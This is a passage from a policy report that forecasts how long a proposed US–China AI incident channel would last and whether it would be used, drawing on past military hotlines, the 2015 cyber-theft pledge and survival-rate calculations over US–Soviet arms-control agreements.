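China has often stopped military talks to show displeasure, usually over American arms sales to Taiwan. The Chinese scholar Yao Yunzhu, quoted by the International Crisis Group, called cancelled or delayed meetings "a low-cost but highly indicative policy tool". China loses little by cancelling, because each meeting achieves little and ending a dialogue breaks no promise about weapons or trade. But cancelling also closes a channel of communication just when the two sides are most likely to misread each other.

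The United States has also suspended military contacts. It cut military ties after the Chinese government's violent crackdown on protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989, and in 2018 it withdrew China's invitation to a large naval exercise over China's military build-up in the South China Sea. That year China postponed talks between the two countries' joint staffs after Washington imposed sanctions on a Chinese military department for buying Russian arms. The staffs had held these talks once, in November 2017, and had not held them again by May 2022.

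Talks have usually resumed after a breakdown. Freeman and McFarland describe a cycle in which Beijing breaks off contact in a crisis and afterwards negotiates a new way to communicate. The 1998 hotline followed the Taiwan Strait crisis, and the 2014 memoranda followed a dispute over American charges against Chinese military hackers. Freeman and McFarland conclude that Beijing values the negotiations as a way to repair relations, which doesn't mean it will use what was agreed in the next crisis. An agreement signed while relations are improving is therefore weak evidence that Beijing will respond when they worsen.

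### Calls that got through

The public record probably makes the channels look worse than they are, because unanswered calls get more news coverage than answered ones. The Defense Telephone Link worked the first time it was used operationally, in May 2008, when Keating called a senior Chinese general about American aircraft carrying relief supplies to earthquake victims in Sichuan. The Pentagon later reported two high-level calls in 2017, three in 2018, six in 2019 and seven in 2020.

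The most valuable calls came in autumn 2020. Rumours had spread in Beijing that President Trump would attack Chinese outposts in the South China Sea to help win re-election. Chinese forces held large drills and raised their readiness. According to Freeman and McFarland, unofficial contacts between experts and retired officers helped inform the Pentagon of Beijing's fears. Several American defence officials, including Milley, then used the link to say no attack was coming. Chinese officials told the Americans that this information was extremely important, and China's defence ministry publicly dismissed the rumours.

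Milley spoke to his Chinese counterpart again on 8 January 2021, two days after rioters stormed the US Capitol. He later told Congress that the Chinese side had asked for the call on 31 December. An eight-day wait was acceptable for a scheduled call, but would have been far too long if either side had feared an attack within hours.

China has also given at least one useful warning. In September 2024 it notified the United States before firing a long-range missile into the Pacific, and the Pentagon welcomed the notice. The same month, the American commander in the Pacific held a video call with the head of China's Southern Theater Command, whose area includes the South China Sea.

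Beijing had more reason to take American calls in 2020 than in 2023, because in 2020 it feared an attack and the Americans could reassure it. In 2023 it felt wronged, and a call offered it little beyond the American side of the story. Chinese experts told the International Crisis Group that Beijing would answer in a "real crisis". The 2020 calls fit that claim only if Beijing decides what counts as a real crisis. An AI incident channel would be more likely to work if warnings contained information the receiving government needed, such as the technical details of an attack spreading through its own networks.

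### Seatbelts for speeders

Many in Beijing also doubt that safety rules make China safer. They think American ships and aircraft near the Chinese coast cause the danger, and that rules making these missions less risky will encourage more of them. Freeman and McFarland compare such rules to "seatbelts" for speeders. A Chinese analyst told the International Crisis Group, "Don't come, and then it will be safe." Chinese forces seldom operate near the United States, so the rules protect Americans far more often than they protect Chinese crews. At maritime talks in 2010, Chinese officers said that any collision would be the Americans' fault.

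The United States replies that the missions are lawful because other countries' forces may operate in the wide belt of sea beyond a state's territorial waters. It blames the danger on reckless Chinese interceptions, and argues that two governments can agree not to hit a ship even if they disagree about whether it should be there, as Washington and Moscow did. It adds that the larger dispute can be discussed in other meetings.

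It is hard to show that rules have made American forces bolder. The United States was flying reconnaissance missions off China long before 2014, and the International Crisis Group attributes the later increase in American activity to Washington's wish to challenge and deter Beijing. But China's position does not depend on the rules having had that effect. If the risk of a collision discourages even a few American missions, China loses a deterrent by removing that risk. Such rules would then require a larger concession from China than they did from the Soviet Union, which may explain why Beijing prefers vague, voluntary ones. China did accept the 2014 rules, though they bind neither side, so Kurt Campbell, a former senior American official, went too far when he wrote in October 2025 that China had resisted "even basic rules of the road" (quoted in The Watch).

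China's interests may be changing as its navy sails farther from home. In 2012 the navy carried out several operations off Hawaii and Guam, in the same kind of waters where China objects to American missions.

Chinese officials also fail to answer for reasons other than the objection. They generally can't speak for their government until its leaders have agreed on a position, which may take days. An official who talks to foreigners too soon could be accused of acting under their influence. Some Chinese officials may also believe that calling first means accepting blame. A written message could help with the delay, because a junior officer could confirm receipt without having to answer it.

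### The pledge on commercial cyber theft

During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2015, both governments promised not to "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give their companies an advantage. The pledge did not cover ordinary espionage. As with the AI arrangement of September 2026, each government announced the pledge and neither signed a treaty. The 2015 pledge demanded more, however, because it required China to give up stolen designs and trade secrets that American officials believed were saving Chinese companies years of work.

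At first the pledge seemed to succeed. In June 2016 the American security company FireEye reported that successful break-ins by the 72 groups it was tracking and suspected of working from China had fallen by about 90 percent in two years. But another security company, CrowdStrike, had said in October 2015 that hackers linked to the Chinese government had been trying to break into American technology and drug companies since the day after the announcement.

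In November 2018, Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said that China had gone well beyond the limits of the agreement. A month later, American prosecutors charged two Chinese men with stealing business secrets in association with China's Ministry of State Security, in a long campaign that prosecutors said had continued into 2018. China denied the accusations.

The decline may have had little to do with the promise, because FireEye traced its start to mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. In May 2014 the United States had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies. Xi was also reorganising the armed forces and cracking down on corruption, which probably curbed officers who hacked for private profit. In the weeks before the 2015 visit, Washington signalled that it was preparing sanctions, which gave Beijing another reason for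 restraint. Some of the hacking may also have gone undetected rather than stopped, because work moved from the military to the Ministry of State Security, whose hackers were better at staying hidden.

The pledge came too late to have caused the early decline, but it could have prolonged the decline. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who now works on AI safety, calls the agreement short-lived and unenforceable. Kimmel points to the word "intent" in the pledge's description of forbidden theft. An investigator may be able to trace stolen files to a Chinese computer, but it is much harder to prove that the thief meant to help a company and not an army. A ban on using AI for certain purposes would raise the same problem.

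No government appears to have withdrawn from the pledge, so it is still formally in place. A forecaster could have called it a success after one year, but by the third year the United States considered it broken. There is little public evidence that the related cybercrime hotline, which opened in 2016, has been used.

### The science and technology agreement

President Jimmy Carter and the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping signed the science and technology agreement in January 1979, the month their countries opened diplomatic relations. It lets government agencies set up joint research but obliges neither side to pay for any project. It lasted through the break after Tiananmen and both crises around the turn of the century, and the two governments usually renewed it for five years at a time.

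Renewal became much harder in 2023. Republicans in Congress argued that the agreement was helping China's military, and the Biden administration agreed to only two extensions of six months each. The agreement lapsed on 27 August 2024. That December the two governments renewed it for five years, backdated to the lapse. The new version covers only basic research and excludes critical and emerging technologies, including AI. It also adds protections for researchers and rules on sharing data.

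The lapse lasted less than four months, so counting it as a permanent ending would be misleading. But the agreement survived by becoming shallower. Its expiry dates also gave opponents a regular chance to attack it, unlike the automatic renewals of the Incidents at Sea agreement.

### The restored channels and the unsigned memorandum

In November 2023, fifteen months after Pelosi's visit, Biden and Xi agreed to resume military contacts. The maritime talks restarted in April 2024 and continued after Trump returned to office. Officers met in Shanghai in April 2025 and in Hawaii that November. The Chinese side called the Hawaii meeting "productive", according to the Daily Tribune's *China, U.S. meet as tensions simmer* (2025).

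After Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, their defence chiefs, Pete Hegseth and Dong Jun, also held talks. *US, China agree to open direct military hotline after Xi-Trump summit* (Pritchett, 2025) reported that the two countries planned to set up military channels "to deconflict and deescalate" problems. Freeman and McFarland dismissed the announcement as a ritual because Washington had been seeking such channels since the 1990s. But regular contact followed. The Department of War's *Readout of December 2025 U.S.-China Defense Policy Coordination Talks* describes that meeting as the nineteenth in an annual series. In July 2026 Alvaro Smith, the Pentagon official responsible for China, said communication between the militaries was "stronger than it has been in years" (Robson, 2026, in *Stars and Stripes*). Smith was praising his own department's work, but the record of meetings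 supports his claim.

The two militaries held maritime talks in Hawaii in May 2026 and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. In Shanghai they reviewed how the 2014 encounter rules had worked that year, according to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026). A working group on crisis communication also met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026) calls this its fourth meeting. The two sides founded a group with almost the same name in 2020, and it had met only once by May 2022.

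The new memorandum on crisis communication has progressed more slowly. In September 2026 the two militaries agreed to sign it "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, told the Associated Press, in a report carried by ABC News, that the emphasis on such working-level arrangements looked like an attempt to make the current stability last.

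On 15 November the Russian magazine Profile, citing sources quoted by the South China Morning Post, reported that negotiators were trying to finish the memorandum before the Shenzhen summit but that disagreements inside the American administration were slowing them down. Five days later, Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) listed the year's military contacts and the summit's results without mentioning that the memorandum had been signed, and neither government appears to have announced a signing since. If Profile's report is right, Washington is now the slower side, whereas in the talks on the telephone link it waited more than three years for Beijing to show interest.

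## What base rate does each class give?

The hotline between Washington and Moscow is 63 years old and still in force, while New START ended after exactly 15 years. Averaging these lifespans doesn't work, because nobody knows how long the hotline will last. Leaving out the agreements still in force would be worse, since they include the longest-lived ones. Researchers who study survival, whether of patients or treaties, instead add up the years each member of a group has been at risk and count the endings in that time.

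### From endings to survival rates

One agreement in force for one year is one agreement-year. The annual hazard h is the chance that an agreement alive at the start of a year ends during it. A forecaster can estimate it as:

h = endings ÷ agreement-years

The chance that an agreement lasts t years is then:

S(t) = exp(−h × t)

If a group of agreements has been in force for a combined 200 agreement-years and four of them have ended, the hazard is 4/200, or 2 percent a year. The chance of an agreement lasting ten years is then exp(−0.2), or 82 percent, where exp means e (about 2.718) raised to the power in brackets. This is a little above 80 percent because each year's 2 percent applies only to the agreements still in force.

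The formula assumes the hazard is the same every year, which is a reasonable first guess for an open-ended agreement but a poor one for a treaty with an expiry date.

If no agreement in the group has ended, the first formula gives a hazard of zero, implying that such agreements never end. A common remedy is to add half an ending, making the estimate 0.5 divided by the number of agreement-years. The half is a convention, and some statisticians would add a whole ending, which doubles the estimate. The choice makes little difference when there are several hundred agreement-years, but it matters when there are only sixty.

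When no agreement in a class has ended, a forecaster also needs an upper bound on the hazard, h. The chance of seeing no endings in T agreement-years is exp(−h × T), which falls to 5 percent when h × T is about 3, so 3/T is an approximate 95 percent upper bound. With no endings in 100 agreement-years, for example, the estimate is 0.5 percent a year and the upper bound is 3 percent.

### What counts as an ending

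A limitation treaty's duration runs from the date it takes legal effect. The risk-reduction measures took effect on signature or within months, so the signing date is close enough for them. The State Department's *Prevention of incidents on and over high seas* (1972), for example, records that the Incidents at Sea agreement entered into force the day it was signed. An agreement's duration ends at withdrawal, expiry or replacement. For a convention, it ends when either great power leaves, even if the other members stay.

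The Soviet collapse does not count as the end of an agreement, because Russia took over the Soviet Union's obligations. A suspension doesn't count either, so New START counts as in force until February 2026, even though Russia stopped carrying out parts of it three years earlier. Dating its end to the suspension would change very little.

Expiry is harder to classify. A month before SALT I expired in 1977, both governments said they would keep honouring it while they negotiated SALT II, according to Global Zero's *From SALT to START*. Russia has made a similar conditional promise about the New START limits. Counting an expiry as an ending therefore records the loss of a legal obligation, which may come years before either side changes its behaviour. Replacement is also hard to classify. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, SORT terminated because New START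 entered into force, and few people would call that a breakdown. It is safest to count every formal ending first and then check how much the base rate changes under narrower rules.

### The three classes compared

Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War* covers all eight US–Soviet risk-reduction measures. It lists seven as in force, six of them as of January 2020, and gives no status for the 1988 agreement on notifying missile launches. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025) reports that after Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, both governments said they would keep giving notice of launches under the 1988 agreement. There has been no known withdrawal from any of the eight since.

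From signature to December 2026, the eight measures add up to about 379 agreement-years. The hotline contributes 63, and each of the two 1989 agreements contributes 37. None of the measures ended in that time, so the estimated hazard is 0.5/379, or 0.13 percent a year, which gives a 99 percent chance of lasting ten years. The upper bound on the hazard is 3/379, or 0.8 percent a year, which gives a 92 percent chance.

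Eight US–Soviet and US–Russian limitation treaties entered into force. According to dates from the Arms Control Association, SALT I lasted 5 years, SORT 7.7, START I and New START 15 each, and the INF Treaty 31.2. The ABM Treaty, which TASS notes took effect on the same day as SALT I, 3 October 1972, lasted 29.7 years. The two testing treaties have each been in force for almost 36 years. Together, the eight treaties account for about 175 agreement-years, and six have ended. That gives a hazard of 3.4 percent a year and a 71 percent chance of lasting ten years.

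For multilateral conventions, the count covers the time that both the United States and China have been members. This class has seven conventions. Four are the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Outer Space Treaty. The other three are the Antarctic Treaty, which demilitarises Antarctica; the Seabed Treaty, which bans weapons of mass destruction from the ocean floor; and the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately.

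The United States and China have both belonged to the Antarctic Treaty since China joined in 1983, to the Seabed Treaty since China joined in 1991, and to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since the United States ratified it in 1995. Their joint membership in the other four treaties began between 1983 and 1997. The seven treaties add up to about 260 years of joint membership, and neither country has left any of them.

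| Class | Endings | Agreement-years | Annual hazard | Lasts 5 years | Lasts 10 years | Lasts 10 years, at the upper bound on the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet risk-reduction measures | 0 | 379 | 0.13% | 99% | 99% | 92% |
| US–Soviet and US–Russian limitation treaties | 6 | 175 | 3.4% | 84% | 71% | 51% |
| Conventions with the US and China as members | 0 | 260 | 0.19% | 99% | 98% | 89% |

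The risk-reduction measures and the conventions give almost the same base rate. The risk-reduction measures ran for 379 agreement-years without an exit. The conventions also had no exits, so the one-point gap between the two classes at ten years comes entirely from their different numbers of agreement-years.

Those two classes also involve different pairs of countries, but the United States and Russia can be compared on both. Both countries have belonged to all seven conventions and to the Partial Test Ban Treaty, for a total of about 410 years, and neither has left any of them. For these two countries, the narrow bilateral measures and the broad conventions have all formally survived.

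Multilateral treaties have a worse record if the count includes those limited to Europe and North America. The United States left the Open Skies Treaty in 2020. Russia left the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which capped tanks, artillery and combat aircraft, in 2023, sixteen years after suspending it. Adding both gives two endings in about 460 treaty-years, or 0.4 percent a year, which means a treaty has a 96 percent chance of lasting ten years. The conventional forces treaty seriously limited armies, so its end fits the pattern of the bilateral limitation treaties.

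The figure for limitation treaties depends heavily on the rule for counting endings.

| Rule | Endings | Annual hazard | Lasts 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every formal ending | 6 | 3.4% | 71% |
| Leave out SORT's replacement by New START | 5 | 2.8% | 75% |
| Count only withdrawals | 2 | 1.1% | 89% |
| Open-ended treaties only (ABM, INF and the two on testing) | 2 | 1.5% | 86% |

Three of the six endings were expiries on dates the governments had chosen in advance. A treaty with a fifteen-year term has almost no chance of expiring in its tenth year and a very high chance of expiring in its fifteenth, so spreading the risk evenly over its life is misleading. The formula implies that 84 percent of limitation treaties last at least five years, but all eight did, though SALT I only just reached its fifth anniversary. Six of the eight, or 75 percent, lasted at least ten years, close to the formula's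 71 percent. If a future AI treaty has a fixed term, a forecaster should use the withdrawal rate for the years before it expires and separately estimate the chance that the governments renew it.

### How many independent cases are there?

The 379 agreement-years behind the risk-reduction figure overstate the evidence, because all eight measures are between the same two countries. A year in which Washington and Moscow did not want to end their agreements adds eight agreement-years without a failure, though all eight may have the same political cause. A breakdown in relations bad enough to end one agreement might also have ended several others.

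At the extreme, a forecaster could treat the whole class as one relationship observed for 63 years. The estimated hazard then rises to 0.5/63 (0.8 percent a year), and the chance of lasting ten years falls from 99 to 92 percent. At the upper bound of 3/63 (4.8 percent a year), that chance is 62 percent. With so little data, the half-ending convention also matters, because adding a whole ending instead of half of one would lower the ten-year figure from 92 to 85 percent.

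Treating all the agreements as one case is probably too severe. The United States left the ABM and INF treaties without leaving the Incidents at Sea agreement or closing the risk reduction centres, so the two governments can end agreements one at a time. They also had several occasions to do so, from the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan to Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The effective amount of evidence is between 63 and 379 years, but nobody has a good way to tell where in that range it falls. A careful forecaster would use the lower figure of 92 percent because it is the weaker claim.

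The same correction applies to the conventions. China and the United States have both belonged to at least one of the seven for about 43 years. Using that period as the sample gives a hazard of 1.2 percent a year and an 89 percent chance of lasting ten years, which falls to 50 percent at the upper bound of the hazard. The ten-year survival rates of 92 and 89 percent are too close, and the samples too small, for a forecaster to prefer either class on that basis.

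Dependence among the agreements also weakens the contrast between risk-reduction measures and limitation treaties. If the risk-reduction measures had the same 3.4 percent annual hazard as the limitation treaties, we would expect about thirteen to end in 379 independent agreement-years (assuming governments replaced each one that ended), and the chance of none ending would be less than one in 100,000. If we instead count the record as 63 years of a single relationship, we would expect about two endings, and the chance of none would be 12 percent. The statistics alone therefore don't rule out luck, but the difference is probably real, because governments had obvious reasons to leave the limitation treaties and hardly any to leave the hotline.

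### Why the life of a treaty is the wrong measure

Suppose that the United States and China each have a 0.5 percent chance per year of leaving an agreement. The figure is invented. If the agreement is bilateral, its hazard is about 1 percent a year, because either exit ends it:

S(10) = exp(−(0.005 + 0.005) × 10) = exp(−0.1) ≈ 90%

The same promise could instead be part of a convention with 191 members, the number the Congressional Research Service gives for the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If every member left at the same rate, about nine countries would leave in ten years. The treaty would almost certainly still be in force, but the chance that both the United States and China were still members would again be 90 percent.

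A convention could still do better at keeping both powers in if membership made each less willing to leave. Halving each country's exit rate to 0.25 percent a year would raise the chance that both are still members after ten years to 95 percent. Schmidt found that countries lose some treaty business with the other members after an exit, which suggests that such an effect exists, though the average loss was small. Helfer's count of exits can't be used to estimate the rate for great powers because it weights every state's exit equally.

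### Evidence from 7,966 American agreements

*Giving the Treaty a Purpose* (Nyarko 2019) can provide a check on these rates from a much larger sample, 7,966 American agreements concluded between 1982 and 2012. It compares how long treaties that went through the Senate lasted with how long executive agreements did, which don't need a two-thirds vote there.

The State Department publishes a yearly list of the agreements it considers in force, and a commercial guide records which ones have dropped off since the year before. Nyarko counted each dropped agreement as having ended. This method is objective, but its dates are slightly imprecise. For example, START I expired in December 2009, too close to the deadline for the 2010 list, so the data show it ending a year late. The study stops at 2012 because the department did not publish separate lists for 2013 and 2014.

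About 20 percent of the agreements ended during the period. The average agreement was observed for 15.26 years, but those that ended had lasted 7.3 years on average. The 7.3-year average understates how long American agreements last because it excludes the four fifths that were still running when the data stopped.

Nyarko doesn't report an overall annual hazard, but the published figures are enough to derive one. Twenty percent of 7,966 agreements is about 1,590 endings, and 7,966 agreements observed for 15.26 years each make about 121,600 agreement-years. The hazard is therefore about 1.3 percent a year, which gives an agreement an 88 percent chance of lasting ten years. Dividing instead by the study's 129,518 yearly observations gives 1.2 percent. Both rates are well above that of the US–Soviet risk-reduction measures and well below that of the limitation treaties.

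Treaties approved by the Senate lasted longer than executive agreements. Nyarko models a typical case, a defence agreement with Mexico concluded in 1982 under President Reagan, and estimates that it had a 15% probability of breaking down by 2012 if it was a treaty and 50% if it was an executive agreement.

The working-paper version of the study gives a second pair of probabilities, 0.14 and 0.4, for nearly the same event. The two pairs agree if 0.15 and 0.5 are cumulative hazards, meaning the sum of the yearly hazards over the thirty years. A cumulative hazard of 0.15 corresponds to a probability of 1 − exp(−0.15), or 14 percent, and one of 0.5 corresponds to 39 percent. The annual hazard would then be about 0.5 percent for treaties and 1.7 percent for executive agreements, and their chances of lasting ten years would be 95 and 85 percent. If 0.5 is a probability, an executive agreement's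 chance of lasting ten years drops to 79 percent.

The gap persisted when Nyarko controlled for the signing president, the subject, the partner country and the party balance in the Senate. One explanation is that winning two thirds of the Senate takes a lot of political effort, so presidents attempt it only for promises they mean to keep. If so, the advantage of treaties should be larger when the president has little Senate support. It was only slightly larger, with treaties having 27 percent of the hazard of executive agreements when support was weak and 31 percent when it was strong. Nyarko calls this evidence preliminary because no president in the period could pass a treaty without votes from the other party.

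*Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos 2019) objects that the study leaves out the most important variable, how long the governments wanted the agreement to last. Many executive agreements were short by design. For example, the United States made a series of agreements with Taiwan on sales of surplus farm goods, changing the products and quantities as markets shifted. Each agreement ended, but the cooperation continued. Koremenos compares such an ending to a patient no longer visiting the hospital because a broken limb has healed.

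The objection is sound, so 1.3 percent a year overstates how often cooperation fails, though it may be about right for how often a particular text goes out of force. A government that wants a short agreement may also choose the executive form for that reason, in which case the Senate vote itself adds less durability than the raw gap suggests.

Koremenos also draws on a random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations treaty series, and finds that governments more often choose a fixed term when they are unsure how the costs and benefits will change. In the 1962 International Coffee Agreement, for example, Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large export quotas, while African producers expected to grow and wanted flexibility. A limited term allowed both groups to sign, and governments adjusted the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983. AI is at least as hard to predict as the coffee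 market, so a future US–China agreement that limits AI may well have an expiry date. The agreement would then be more likely to end formally at some point, but that would not show that either side lacked commitment.

Nyarko's sample cannot show whether bilateral or multilateral agreements last longer. Only 6 percent of the agreements were multilateral, and the published results do not include a separate hazard for them. Also, 20 percent of the multilateral agreements were Senate treaties, compared with 5 percent of all agreements, so a simple comparison would not separate the effect of the number of parties from the effect of the form of approval.

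The US–Soviet agreements show that legal form alone can be a misleading guide to whether an agreement will last. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States concluded the hotline memorandum and the 1973 agreement on preventing nuclear war as executive agreements, without approval by Congress. Both are still in force. Of the six limitation treaties that ended, five had the Senate's consent, and both houses of Congress approved the sixth, SALT I, by joint resolution. American law requires treaty approval or legislation for an obligation to limit the armed forces. Demanding agreements therefore tend to go through the more formal process, and they also give later governments more reason to leave.

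The data also cover only binding agreements, so none of the 7,966 has the same legal status as the September 2026 dialogue and incident channel, which are non-binding. Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway argue in *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (2022) that non-binding arrangements increasingly overshadow both treaties and executive agreements.

### Agreements missing from the lists

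Every rate so far covers only agreements that two governments concluded. Of the ten limitation treaties the two sides signed, SALT II and START II never entered into force, so they contribute neither endings nor agreement-years. Six of the other eight lasted ten years, which is 75 percent of the treaties that took effect but 60 percent of those signed. Including negotiations that never reached a signature would lower the rate further, but there is no complete list of them.

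The record of conventions can also overstate how likely a reluctant state is to stay in one, because governments choose which conventions to join. Suppose that ten states are considering a ban on some weapon. Six have no use for the weapon and would each leave the ban at a rate of 0.2 percent a year. The other four rely on it and would each leave at a rate of 5 percent a year. If only the first six join, we would estimate from the record that a member has a 98 percent chance of staying for ten years. If one of the other four signed under pressure, its chance would be 61 percent. This selection partly explains the clean record of the United States and China in seven conventions, since both stayed out of the bans on mines and cluster munitions.

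The choice of treaties can also bias the result. Including the Paris Agreement on climate change with the seven conventions would add two American exits in only about nine years of joint membership. The combined exit rate would be 0.7 percent a year, and the ten-year survival rate would be 93 percent. But a forecaster who adds Paris because the United States left it should also add the many routine treaties on post, aviation and shipping that both countries have kept.

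The eight US–Soviet risk-reduction measures are themselves a favourable selection. Russia Matters also lists five later bilateral arrangements between the United States and Russia:

- a 1994 declaration by presidents Clinton and Yeltsin that their missiles would no longer target each other's countries
- a working group on arms control and international security, set up in 2009
- a working group on the security of information technology, set up in 2013
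- a 2015 memorandum on safe flying over Syria
- an understanding of 2017 on a dividing line between their forces in Syria

Both working groups stopped after the 2014 crisis over Ukraine. The memorandum on flights was still in force in January 2020, and the status of the other two arrangements was unclear. If those two were still in effect then, the five arrangements had two endings in about 38 agreement-years. That is a hazard of 5 percent a year and a 59 percent chance of lasting ten years. The sample is tiny, and suspensions count as endings because an informal group has nothing to withdraw from. Adding the five to the original eight still gives a 95 percent chance of lasting ten years, but only because the older agreements contribute nine tenths of the agreement-years.

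The 2013 group is probably the closest US–Russian precedent for a channel on AI incidents. The two governments set it up alongside an arrangement to exchange technical warnings about cyber threats, and decided to use the existing links between the nuclear risk reduction centres. The group lasted about a year but the centres survived, so work on a new subject can evidently end even when the channel it uses continues.

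### The chance that the two sides use it

The hotline's use in crises is much harder to turn into a rate than formal survival, because nobody has counted the occasions on which leaders might have used it and did not. Besides the Cold War crises in which leaders used it, President Barack Obama used it in October 2016 to warn Putin against disrupting the American election through hacking, Russia Matters notes.

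Regular meetings are easier to count. The American and Soviet navies seem to have held their Incidents at Sea review every year from 1973 to 2012. If the later breaks fell where the evidence suggests, they held only five in the fourteen years from 2013 to 2026. Averaging the whole period gives an 83 percent chance of a meeting in any one year, but the rate since 2013 is 36 percent. The overall average is high because it includes decades when both sides wanted to meet, so it is a poor guide to years when relations are bad.

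There was a similar gap in higher-level contact. The US and Russia suspended a senior military channel in autumn 2021 and agreed to restart it only in February 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and Russia agree to restart military communications*. The channel was therefore closed when Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine and for almost four years afterwards, although a separate line for avoiding clashes was open.

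The United States and China have had five serious tests of crisis communication since 1999: the Belgrade bombing, the Hainan collision, the war scare of autumn 2020, Pelosi's visit to Taiwan and the balloon. Senior officials talked promptly enough to help only in 2020. Adding half a success and half a failure, to match the half-ending used earlier, gives an estimated success rate of 1.5 out of 6, or 25 percent. With so few cases, the 95 percent range for one success in five runs from about 1 to 72 percent. The count may also be too pessimistic because it omits any crises that a call quietly prevented.

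Routine notices, such as those of missile launches, have a better record. If the AI channel works the same way, the chance that it is used should be well above 25 percent. A cautious range for the chance that the channel is used in a serious incident is 25 to 75 percent, with 50 percent as a starting point for someone who knows nothing about its design. This range is a judgement, and the cases are too few and too uneven to support anything more exact.

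If the arrangement has a 92 percent chance of formally lasting ten years and a 50 percent chance of being used, the chance of a working arrangement is 46 percent. Raising the chance of formal survival to 99 percent adds less than four percentage points, whereas raising the chance of use from 25 to 75 percent moves the result from 23 to 69 percent. Most of the uncertainty in the forecast therefore comes from whether the two governments would use the channel, and neither the bilateral measures nor the conventions provide a reliable rate for that.

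## How far does the US–Soviet experience carry over to the United States and China?

The 92 percent chance that a risk-reduction measure formally lasts ten years comes from Washington's dealings with Moscow. A forecaster who applies it to the September 2026 AI channel assumes that Beijing will treat such a measure as Moscow did, and that an AI incident resembles a missile launch or a near miss at sea. The type of agreement matches. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) classes the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals less opaque to each other. They are not arms control, in Lonergan's view, because they would not slow either country's AI development and include no means of enforcement or verification. It is less clear that the two governments and the subject match.

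### What the proposals borrow

Ruhl proposed an AI incidents hotline in June 2024, a few weeks after the Geneva talks, drawing on the 1963 hotline and the 1971 accidents agreement. The 1971 agreement required advance notice of some missile launches. The AI version could similarly have the two governments announce new military systems that use AI and major training runs, the long computations that produce a new model. These notices would demand more than the hotline did, because they would reveal training plans, which are commercial secrets. Ruhl compared the notices to the reports that a 2023 executive order required American companies to make to their own government, but Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

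Ruhl gives two examples of when a leader might call. In the first, an American drone loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and the US military wants Beijing to know that whatever the drone does next is unintended. In the second, China learns that an AI system built in a third country is buying up assets on stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure, and the two powers have only minutes to act.

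Ruhl admits that Beijing has ignored the existing lines, but sees this as all the more reason to build the habit of using them. Washington and Moscow did acquire that habit, using their hotline dozens of times, according to an article in War on the Rocks. In 1983 US Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger called it "invaluable in major crises". But the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both leaders before they installed the line. Beijing's refusal to take calls in 1999 and 2023 suggests that a line doesn't create the habit by itself.

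The most detailed design comes from Karson and Koh at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American research group. After the May 2026 summit in Beijing, they recommended a voluntary bilateral channel that would carry only technical facts about incidents. Officials would not use it to trade intelligence, assign blame or argue about AI policy. They would exchange routine messages between emergencies to keep it working. Civilian agencies would run it because political quarrels are especially likely to disrupt military contacts.

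Karson and Koh use the nuclear risk reduction centres as their Cold War model. A State Department official directs the American centre, with a senior military officer as deputy. For AI, the deputy could come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US office that tests advanced models. China's foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the lead AI regulator. The model is a good choice because the centres have kept exchanging messages since 2022, while the presidents stopped using their hotline. So far, though, the US Treasury and Chinese trade officials have led the US–China talks.

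A later memo from the institute (IAPS) recommends a standard template for warnings, so that officials would not have to write one from scratch in an emergency. For the wider dialogue, the institute's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, proposes a standing body adapted from the 1998 US–China maritime agreement, with subgroups that include technical officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists. The body would agree on definitions, share information routinely, set up notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. The maritime agreement involves the same two governments, but it is a less encouraging precedent than the Soviet one because the maritime talks have stopped several times.

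Knight and Singer (2026), in the Foreign Affairs essay *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, draw on scientific cooperation rather than the hotline or the Incidents at Sea agreement. They recall that American scientists shared information with the Soviet Union about technologies to prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The best known of these is the permissive action link, which keeps a weapon from working without the right code. Each government had reason to want the other's weapons locked. Knight and Singer propose that the United States and China discuss how to test AI models for dangerous abilities and how to build safeguards, while keeping secret the exact methods that make models misbehave. For example, the two countries could compare ways to study in the laboratory whether AI helps people make dangerous compounds, using harmless experiments as substitutes.

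The same idea has already been tried with China, and it went badly. According to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), earlier contacts were an important reason why the United States and the Soviet Union could cooperate on nuclear locks. With China, the lack of earlier contacts got in the way even though circumstances tended to favour sharing. RAND infers that some engagement now may be needed to make cooperation on AI safety possible later. The episode helps little in estimating how long an agreement will last, because a government that has learned how a lock works keeps that knowledge even if relations worsen.

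### Détente, parity, spending and secrecy

Susan Thornton, the State Department's senior official for East Asia until 2018, thinks Americans who cite the Soviet precedent overlook basic differences. She gave four in a Stimson Center commentary written during the Biden administration.

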